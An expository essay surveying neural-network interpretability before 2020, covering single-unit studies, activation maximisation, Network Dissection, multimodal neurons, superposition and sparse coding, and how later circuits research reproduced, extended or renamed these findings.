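# Interpretability research before 2020 and what later work rediscovered

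## What interpretability research was before 2020, and what the circuits programme proposed

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A programmer chooses the network's shape and a training procedure, which then sets the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, by repeated correction on examples. Nobody writes those numbers, so nobody knows in advance what they do. Alan Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

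In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group at OpenAI, suggested studying a neural network roughly as a biologist studies tissue under a microscope, one unit and one connection at a time. Much of the field's present vocabulary comes from that essay and the articles that followed it, a line of research known as the circuits programme. Researchers in vision, speech and language had already been asking many of the same questions for years, and some of their answers reappear in later work, sometimes without citing the earlier research.

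### One small network

A simple network could take as input the brightness of two pixels in a picture, x₁ for the left pixel and x₂ for the right. Two middle units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and a last unit adds them to give y = h₁ + h₂.

A unit, also called a neuron, is one element of the network, and it outputs a single number for each input. It multiplies each number it receives by a fixed factor, the weight for that connection, and adds up the results. Here the weights into the first middle unit are +1 and −1. Most units also add a constant, the bias, which is zero in this example. The operation max(0, ·), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then replaces any negative total with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this one, a stack of units could only compute what a single weighted sum can. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer.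 The two middle units form a hidden layer, so called because it is neither the input nor the output.

If the left pixel has brightness 5 and the right pixel has brightness 2, the first unit outputs 3, the second outputs 0, and y is 3. If the pixels are swapped, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, but y is still 3. If the pixels are equal, both units output 0 and so y is 0. So y shows how much the pixels differ but not which one is brighter. The number a unit outputs is its activation. The hidden layer's activation is the list (3, 0) in the first case and (0, 3) in the second, and the layer's representation is the way such lists encode the inputs.

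Much later argument depends on the idea of a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as one quantity. In the small network, h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁ − x₂, the signed difference between the inputs. Neither unit carries that quantity alone, but the two together do. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, can therefore be represented by a single unit ("the left pixel is brighter", in h₁) or by a direction (the signed difference). Someone who inspects units one by one will find the first kind of feature but may miss the second.

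### What researchers were asking

Before 2020 most studies of a network's insides put one of three questions.

The first is what a unit responds to. In the small network one can read the answer off the weights, but in a network with thousands of units and several layers, researchers usually had to find it by experiment, for instance by searching for the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists studies of single units and filters in deep networks going back to 2009.

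Another question is how to compare two representations. If the two-pixel network is trained again, its units might come out in the opposite order, so that the layer outputs (0, 3) instead of (3, 0). Comparing the outputs unit by unit would then show a complete mismatch, even though the two networks do exactly the same thing. The similarity would be even harder to spot if the second network had mixed its units together. A useful comparison has to ignore such differences and keep the ones that matter, but it isn't obvious in advance which ones matter.

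A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affected the output. With pixels at 5 and 2, making the left pixel one step brighter raises y by one, and doing the same to the right pixel lowers it by one, so the map is (+1, −1). With the pixels at 2 and 5, the signs change. Both maps are correct, but neither shows that the network computes an absolute difference, because each describes the network's behaviour near one input, where one of the ReLUs is off and the rest of the arithmetic is plain addition.

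The difference between explaining one answer and explaining the network already had names before 2020. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that researchers on language and speech were separating "prediction interpretability" from "model interpretability", or local from global introspection. Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between why a model made a particular decision and how it solves a whole class of problems.

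Language researchers also relied heavily on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, call this the most common way of connecting parts of a network with linguistic properties. Researchers use probes to learn what a representation contains, so probing belongs with the work on units and representations more than with saliency.

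### From the 1980s to language models

Researchers have examined the insides of trained networks for about as long as they have used back-propagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) introduced many readers to the method. It also printed the weights of a trained network and explained them, to show that hidden units could learn something useful.

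The task was to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence about that, so a network without hidden units can't do it. Theirs had two hidden units, and training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Leaving out the bias, the total input to one of the hidden units came out as

14.2 (x₁ − x₆) − 3.6 (x₂ − x₅) + 7.2 (x₃ − x₄).

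Each bracket compares an input with its mirror image, and is 0 if they match and +1 or −1 if they don't. For a symmetrical row the sum is therefore zero, and a negative bias keeps the unit off. Mismatches can't cancel each other, because the three weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4. The smaller two, 3.6 and 7.2, add up to less than the largest, 14.2, so any mismatch leaves a total at least 3.4 away from zero. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any mismatch turns on one of the two units, and that unit suppresses the output. With no mismatch, both stay off and the output's own positive bias turns it on. This is the two-pixel network with three pairs instead of one, a smoother activation function in place of the ReLU, and the output inverted.

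The explanation covers every possible input, and a reader can check it by hand. In a longer account of the same work, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that they were surprised to find that two hidden units were always enough, and that the network's solution was more elegant than those they had thought of. Their work includes some of the cleanest early examples of a readable network, but they warned that hidden units with simple interpretations were the exception, especially in networks with more units than the task required, because the information usually lay in the pattern across units.

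A second network in the 1986 paper was closer to what researchers now look for. It learned facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer" about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The input represented each person with a separate unit and contained no information about nationality, generation or branch of the family. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. One hidden unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

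Other researchers did related work on language. According to Belinkov and Glass, David Rumelhart and James McClelland studied a network that learned the English past tense, and built a version with only eight inputs and eight outputs so that they could describe it completely. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on artificial sentences. He plotted their activations over time, clustered words by the activations they produced, and projected the activations onto dimensions that tracked properties such as singular and plural. Belinkov and Glass still considered these methods relevant in 2018, and their survey includes many recent examples of each.

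In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network for recognising objects in photographs, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Bau treats this as the turning point. Engineers who had preferred models they could read, such as decision trees, saw how much accuracy they could gain from models not designed to be readable. Until then, it was mainly psychologists using networks as models of the mind who analysed them after training. Now engineers urgently needed to do so too.

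Language researchers followed a few years later. In October 2018 Alishahi and colleagues organised BlackboxNLP, the first workshop devoted to analysing neural networks for language. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. The workshop covered all three of the older questions. One group generated word sequences that maximised a chosen unit's activation; another compared a language model's activations with those of networks trained to label words or topics; several computed saliency scores for words or slices of sound.

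The Circuits articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online journal. They mostly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 units, and the plan was to go through it unit by unit. Later articles sorted the units of the first five layers into families, described some of those families in detail, and rebuilt one of the learned algorithms by hand.

The programme moved to language models in December 2021, after several of the people involved had left OpenAI for Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took apart very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These had at most two layers and contained only attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Elhage and colleagues left out the layers of ordinary units that a full transformer also has,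 and said they had made much less progress with those. They also wrote that no project comparable to the vision work yet existed for language models. That may be fair if it refers to full reverse-engineering, but there was already a good deal of related work, including by researchers who had been at BlackboxNLP three years earlier.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues presented their case as three claims, modelled on the three in Theodor Schwann's early cell theory of 1839. They acknowledged that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, but thought a strong statement was worth making even if part of it turned out to be wrong.

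The circuits programme's first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that they can be rigorously studied and understood. Often the direction is a single neuron. The main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Four arguments concerned the neurons' behaviour: images optimised to excite a neuron turn into curves, photographs that excite it contain curves, drawn curves excite it when they are at the right angle, and as a picture is rotated, the response moves to the next neuron in the family. Three more arguments came from the weights. The connections from earlier neurons make sense for detecting curves, later neurons use the curve detector's output to detect circles and spirals, and weights set by hand from this understanding largely reproduce the detector's behaviour.

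"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) acknowledged that not everyone would accept its claim that units in neural networks detect understandable features. Some researchers held that vision networks rely mainly on texture, so a unit that seems to detect dogs might be detecting fur. The paper also described units that respond to several unrelated things, and called them a major challenge for the approach.

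The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. For example, the positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation lie along a curve, while early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for the symmetry network, but it is harder to be sure of because it concerns a network trained on photographs, with thousands of units and no short list of possible inputs to check. Olah and colleagues conceded that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They based their case on prediction, arguing that someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change if the weights are edited.

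The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They were most cautious about this claim. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier researchers had found that units in different networks can be highly correlated, but this doesn't show that the units detect the same feature, since a fur detector and a dog detector would also be correlated. Much of the programme's value depends on universality, although its method does not. If features recur, a catalogue made from one network helps with the next. Otherwise, each important model has to be studied from scratch.

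### Why "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Chris Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and trace its first public use to the Circuits articles. In later posts that they quote, Olah explains that around 2018, interpretability in machine learning at large mostly meant saliency maps for images, which many people distrusted after a series of critical papers. A senior colleague at Google Brain told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would get such sceptics to reconsider, because the aim was now to understand how a network's weights implement an algorithm.

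The two-pixel network illustrates the distinction that the term "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to draw. A saliency map gives (+1, −1) for one input and (−1, +1) for another, whereas an account of the mechanism describes what the weights compute for all inputs. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The term was clear enough as a contrast with image saliency, but less clear in language research, where many people had never relied on saliency. It has since come to name a community as well as a method.

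### Four verdicts on an earlier finding

Saying that later work "rediscovered" a finding can mean four different things. Later researchers reproduced a finding if they made the same claim on new evidence. They extended it if they added something the earlier work could not have shown, perhaps because the networks of the time were too small or because nobody had intervened on them. They renamed it if they used a new term for the same idea. They overlooked it if they worked on the same question but did not take it up.

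More than one of these labels can apply to a single finding. If a group independently arrives at an old result it has never heard of, the result was both overlooked and reproduced. Universality also fits several. Olah and colleagues renamed the idea as it applies to features, acknowledging that it had earlier been called "convergent learning". They also reproduced it, though weakly, by finding curve detectors in several networks. They added the claim that whole circuits recur along with the features. That would count as an extension if someone showed it, but nobody had done so by March 2020.

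## Finding out what a single unit responds to

The methods for studying single units in artificial networks come from experiments on animals. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at edges in a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) treats work on artificial units as a version of the same experiment. The researcher looks for the inputs that excite a unit most and infers what the unit detects. Artificial networks make this much easier, because a researcher can record every unit at once, try millions of inputs and calculate exactly how each pixel affects each activation.

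### Collecting the strongest inputs

The simplest method is to run many inputs through the network, rank them by one unit's activation and look at the top of the list. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to compare two networks with the same design as AlexNet. One was trained on 1.3 million photographs to classify objects. The other was trained on 2.4 million photographs to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in the scenes.

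A list of top pictures doesn't show which part of each picture matters. A unit whose top pictures are all bedrooms might be detecting beds, lamps or wallpaper. Zhou and colleagues therefore covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch of each top picture, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed each time. Large changes marked the region that mattered. For units in the deepest layer they tested this way, that region averaged about 72 pixels across, although each unit could receive input from a region 195 pixels across.

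Crowd workers then looked at the top 60 regions for each unit, named a common theme, marked the regions that didn't fit it, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, an object or something else. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their regions. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple shapes. Of the 256 units in the scene network's deepest convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a different type of lamp. This network had more object detectors than the one trained on objects.

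Zhou and colleagues also asked why the network had detectors for these objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a separate set of labelled scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the best clue to the type of scene. The second correlation suggests that training produces detectors for whatever helps with the task. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and they could not say whether those units had failed to learn anything or represented scenes in some other way, such as by texture.

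The method can only find what is in the collection. Nguyen and colleagues add that the top few pictures may show only one of several things that activate a unit. They mention a unit that responded to both human and lion faces. If its top few pictures had included no lions, it would have seemed to respond only to human faces.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had already raised similar problems. How many top examples should one keep, and how does one work out what they have in common? Their alternative was to construct the best input instead of looking for it in a collection. If a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, the task is to find

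x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

which means the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed overall size ρ. Without that limit, the search could often raise the activation indefinitely just by making the picture more intense. The search starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Training adjusts the weights to suit the inputs, whereas activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input.

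In the two-pixel network, the first middle unit receives x₁ − x₂. The best input of a given size has a positive left pixel and an equally large negative right pixel, so it is a picture of the weights, +1 and −1. Erhan and colleagues point out that this holds for first-layer units in general. For deeper units, the best input has to be found by search, which might end at a different picture from each starting point. The researchers tried nine random starts on units in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also checked whether a unit's pattern would excite other units in its layer, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units.

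In larger networks the plain search tends to produce noise. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no person would recognise one. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), which is larger for less natural pictures:

x* = arg max (a(x) − R(x)).

Each step then moves the picture by ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ weight the activation a and the penalty R. One common penalty, total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the result is a smoother picture with somewhat lower activation. Other researchers penalised extreme pixel values, or blurred or shifted the picture slightly before each step.

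These penalties made the pictures recognisable, but a "bell pepper" picture might still contain several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only what pepper skin looks like, or adjusting pixels one by one may be a bad way to draw a whole pepper. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* leaves this open. In 2016, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* introduced a stronger constraint, a second network that generates realistic pictures from a short code. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, and the results look almost like photographs. However, the search can find only pictures that the second network can generate, so some of the realism comes from that network and not from the unit under study.

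Le, Ranzato and colleagues combined activation maximisation with top examples in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), which became well known for its face and cat units. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion adjustable weights to reproduce unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate.

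The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, while always answering "no face" would score 64.8%. Choosing the best of many units after seeing their scores inflates the top score, so comparisons with other scores selected this way are more informative. The best of 100,000 simple linear filters reached 74%, and the best unit in a one-layer network reached 71%. When Le and colleagues removed the frames in which a standard face detector had found a face and retrained the network, its best unit scored 72.5%. The original unit's top 48 test pictures and the picture made by optimisation both supported the interpretation that it responds to faces. Other units reached 74.8% for cat faces and 76.7% for human bodies, on test sets with the same 64.8% baseline. The cat unit's ten-point improvement over the baseline is a real effect, but the unit is far from a reliable cat detector.

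By the time of the Circuits articles, researchers usually called activation maximisation "feature visualisation", and it was one of the circuits programme's main tools. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pictures it produces show how a network handles ordinary photographs, using InceptionV1, the network the programme had studied most. They reasoned that if a picture made for the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

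Geirhos and colleagues compared the network's responses to artificial pictures and photographs layer by layer. They used a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The artificial pictures scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a cat picture made by optimisation resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an artificial picture could differ harmlessly in colours and edges, but the mismatch extended into layers whose units reportedly respond to parts of objects. They also showed that someone who can edit a network can make its visualisations display almost anything while barely changing how it processes photographs.

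Geirhos and colleagues added a mathematical argument, which two small units can illustrate. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂ − 9). Both reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is 1 and the right is 0, and both output 0 when the right pixel is brighter, so activation maximisation gives the same picture for each. But at brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that if all one knows about a unit is that it belongs to some neural network, no method of predicting its output from its highest and lowest points can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the value halfway between them.

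That worst-case result applies to someone who knows only the extremes, and few researchers rely on those alone. Olah and colleagues also used photographs, drawn curves and the weights themselves to support their account of curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues quote a 2017 article in which Olah and others concede that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues advise using it to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with examples from a dataset, as Olah's group had also recommended. The layer-by-layer comparison is harder to answer, because it used an unmodified network and the same method of making pictures as the circuits researchers.

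### Network Dissection

Top examples and activation maximisation both require someone to look at pictures and choose a word for what the unit responds to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a measurement. They built a collection called Broden from existing image sets that already had labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. They also labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

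Most image networks of the time were convolutional, which means that a unit repeats the same calculation at every position in a picture. Its output is a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the unit responds. Network Dissection compares that map with the labels:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
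3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture and mark the pixels where the unit is above its threshold. These pixels form the mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled region, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union.
5. If the highest-scoring concept is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

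Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 500, and they share 100. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 100 = 800 pixels, so the score is 100/800 = 0.125 and the unit counts as a lamp detector. The cut-off is low. With the same mask and label sizes, 35 shared pixels would be enough, even though more than 90% of the mask would then lie outside any lamp. These examples use a single picture, whereas Bau and colleagues added up the counts over all the relevant pictures before dividing. They report that other cut-offs changed how many detectors they found but left the ranking of networks the same. The scores are therefore better for comparing networks than for deciding what a particular unit does.

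"Network Dissection" also compared its automatic labels with human ones. For units that people could interpret in the fifth convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can only use concepts in Broden, which had too few words for the simple patterns in early layers. A unit that detects something outside the list looks uninterpretable even if its behaviour is clear.

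The score also let Bau and colleagues test whether single units are special. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. If that is generally true, a unit is just one direction among many, and we learn little about how the network organises information by naming units. In the two-pixel network, for example, rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees replaces h₁ and h₂ with scaled versions of h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂, which are the signed difference and the absolute difference between the pixels. Both are as easy to describe as the original units.

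Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and leave the network's output unchanged. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In this network, at least, training had lined up concepts with individual units more than chance would. This new evidence on an old question depended on a measure that doesn't change with the person looking at the pictures. The method keeps only the best label for each unit, so the result doesn't show that every unit has one meaning.

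### Units that track text

A unit in a recurrent network has a new activation at each step through a text, so one can colour each character by the unit's activation and look for a pattern. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this for networks trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. One unit's activation started high on each line and fell until the line ended, which would help predict the line break. Other units were active inside quotation marks, in comments, or in the brackets after an "if", and another became more active as the code's indentation increased.

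Training had passed error signals back over only 100 characters, yet the quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. However, they chose their examples for clarity and did not report how many units could be explained this way.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever measured how much a unit explained and ran an experiment that changed its value, neither of which the earlier text study had done. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's activations, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit.

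A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The unit's value therefore carried almost all the network's information about whether a review was favourable, although the network hadn't been trained to judge reviews. Radford and colleagues tested the unit on labelled reviews from a different website than the training data, so the result doesn't depend on a few striking examples.

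They then set the unit's value by hand and had the network generate reviews. At +1 the reviews were favourable, such as one beginning "Just what I was looking for." At −1 they were complaints about poor fit, broken products and wasted money. Every negative sample contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. The experiment still showed that the unit affected what the network wrote, which a list of top inputs can't show. Earlier researchers had tested units by switching them off, but here setting one to a chosen value changed the text in a predictable way.

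Radford and colleagues called it an open question why sentiment ended up in one unit. They suggested that sentiment may be very useful for predicting the rest of a review, and that the network's gates, which act on each unit separately, might make individual concepts more likely to be represented by single units.

Units in language models are sometimes harder to label, because the pattern they seem to respond to can change with the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking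 documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and given the unit the wrong name.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a unit's strongest inputs or a random selection. Two people independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, and in 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The most damaging result was that they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, which are randomly chosen combinations of the 768 numbers.

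Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, with each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

The random directions seem to contradict the rotation result for AlexNet. One likely reason is that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined BERT's final output, where no function like ReLU acts on each number separately, so there is less reason for a concept to line up with a single number. Their results are weaker evidence about the hidden units between BERT's attention layers, which do pass through such a function. The criticism of top examples applies much more widely. It doesn't undermine Radford's sentiment unit, because the evidence for that unit included labelled reviews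 from a second website and an intervention. Karpathy's cells are easier to doubt, at least as a guide to how typical such units are.

### Multimodal neurons

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported brain cells that responded to particular people, such as Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted. The "Halle Berry" cell responded to photographs of her, drawings of her and her written name. Le and colleagues cited this research as one reason to look for a face unit, but their unit detected faces in general and had no connection with names.

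Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a closer counterpart in CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match pictures with their captions. One unit in its vision network responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to a picture of the word "spider". A person-detecting unit in the older InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. CLIP had no Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for the television series "Friends" responded to her.

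The two main tools, top examples and activation maximisation, were old. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, says that many classical techniques applied directly to CLIP. Goh and colleagues cited Erhan, Zhou, Karpathy and Bau. Radford, who had found the sentiment unit, developed CLIP and advised on the project. This is a clear case of extension, because the later researchers knew the earlier work and used it to find a kind of unit that earlier vision networks were not known to contain.

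Goh and colleagues also looked beyond the inputs that activated a unit most strongly. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 pictures that produced many different levels of activation. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures were related to Trump. At lower levels the unit also responded to associates such as Mike Pence, and pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. drove its activation below zero. A list of only the top pictures would have missed these associations. They therefore likened these units to broad topics and were wary of calling them "concept neurons".

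OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 50 units from the same layer. They judged that 76% were interpretable, 18% had several understandable meanings, and 6% were still unexplained. With such a small sample, the share of interpretable units in the whole layer could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. CLIP could also often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI reported finding no "San Francisco" neuron and suspected that the information was stored as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated form.

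Because the units respond to writing, writing can also mislead CLIP. When Goh and colleagues covered a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. They could use what they had learned about the units to explain the mistake, a practical benefit that few earlier studies of single units could offer.

### Descriptions written by language models

People can't examine hundreds of thousands of units one at a time. In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work with GPT-4 in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with the activation of one GPT-2 unit at each word, and asked it for a short description of what the unit responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the unit's activations on other passages, and they scored the description by how closely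 the predictions matched the real activations.

Network Dissection had already automated the labelling, but only with words from a fixed list, whereas a language model can write any description. Each description is also tested differently, by how well it predicts activations on text that the model did not see when writing it. A description that fits only the top examples should score badly if the test passages are varied enough, which partly answers the objection from BERT.

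Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Bills and colleagues found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, even by their most generous measure. That figure is not directly comparable with the 76% for CLIP, because people judged CLIP's units by looking at pictures, while Bills and colleagues scored written predictions for a different kind of network. A low score could also mean that a unit has no simple role, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-4 was bad at turning a good description into numbers. Cammarata now puts much of the blame on the tools and the older models studied. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that descriptions written by AI agents can be used to distinguish passages that activate a unit from random text with 95% accuracy.

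## Units with several meanings, word vectors and sparse dictionaries

If many units have no short description, the reason may be that the network doesn't keep each concept in its own unit. Researchers in the 1980s expected this. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite theoretical work by Geoffrey Hinton from 1981, which suggested that what a network represents need not line up with its individual units. Later in the decade, Paul Smolensky argued that the concepts in such a network correspond to patterns over units.

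The two-pixel network spreads the signed difference over both hidden units, but rotating the layer gives each of its two features its own unit. No rotation can do this when a layer has more features than units, a case researchers now call superposition.

### Multifaceted units

Activation maximisation usually returns one picture per unit, even if very different pictures would activate it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, obtained several pictures per unit by starting the search from different images. For the "bell pepper" output unit, they sorted about 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers into ten clusters, based on the activations each photograph produced in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and began a search from each blurry average. The results included a single red pepper on a white background,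 several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Searches for the "grocery store" unit produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park.

For each hidden unit, they clustered the 1,000 test pictures that activated it most. They reported several facets for units in every layer, and more in the higher layers. The researcher chooses how many groups the clustering returns, so the figure of ten facets per unit doesn't measure how many a unit has. The evidence for multiple facets is that different pictures activate the same unit.

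Sharkey and colleagues list this paper, and a 2015 one by Wei and colleagues that Nguyen's group credited, among the early reports of what researchers now call polysemantic units. That is partly right, but the later term covers only units that respond to unrelated things, which are the hard part of the earlier finding to explain. Most of the published facets are related. Red and green peppers are both peppers, and training requires an output unit for "grocery store" to respond to everything with that label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an unrelated pair, describing a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

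### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and the network has three features to store. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the layer's activation is (1, 0). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings, known as interference, are negative, so a ReLU replaces them with zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0 and 0. The same method works when either of the other features is present alone.

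When features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which leaves the correct two features at half their strength. If feature 1 stays at strength 1 but feature 2 has strength 0.5, their readings are 0.75 and 0, so feature 2 is lost. If all three features have strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

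The arrangement therefore depends on the features being sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. If three features each appear independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of inputs. If each appears in 50% of inputs, two or more appear together in half of them.

The first unit rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, while the second rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3. Finding the features requires working out the three directions from the activations alone. Even when the directions are known, the same activation can be described in more than one way. Because the three directions add up to zero, the activation (1, 0) equals both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The assumption that few features are active at once rules out the longer description.

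### Sparse coding

Sparse coding turns that assumption into a quantity a computer can minimise. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the method in 1996 as a model of the visual cortex. Trained on patches of natural photographs, it learned small edge-like patterns similar to those that excited the cells Hubel and Wiesel had recorded.

Given a collection of activations xᵢ, the method looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are directions, and a list of coefficients aᵢ for each activation. It chooses them to minimise

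Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ).

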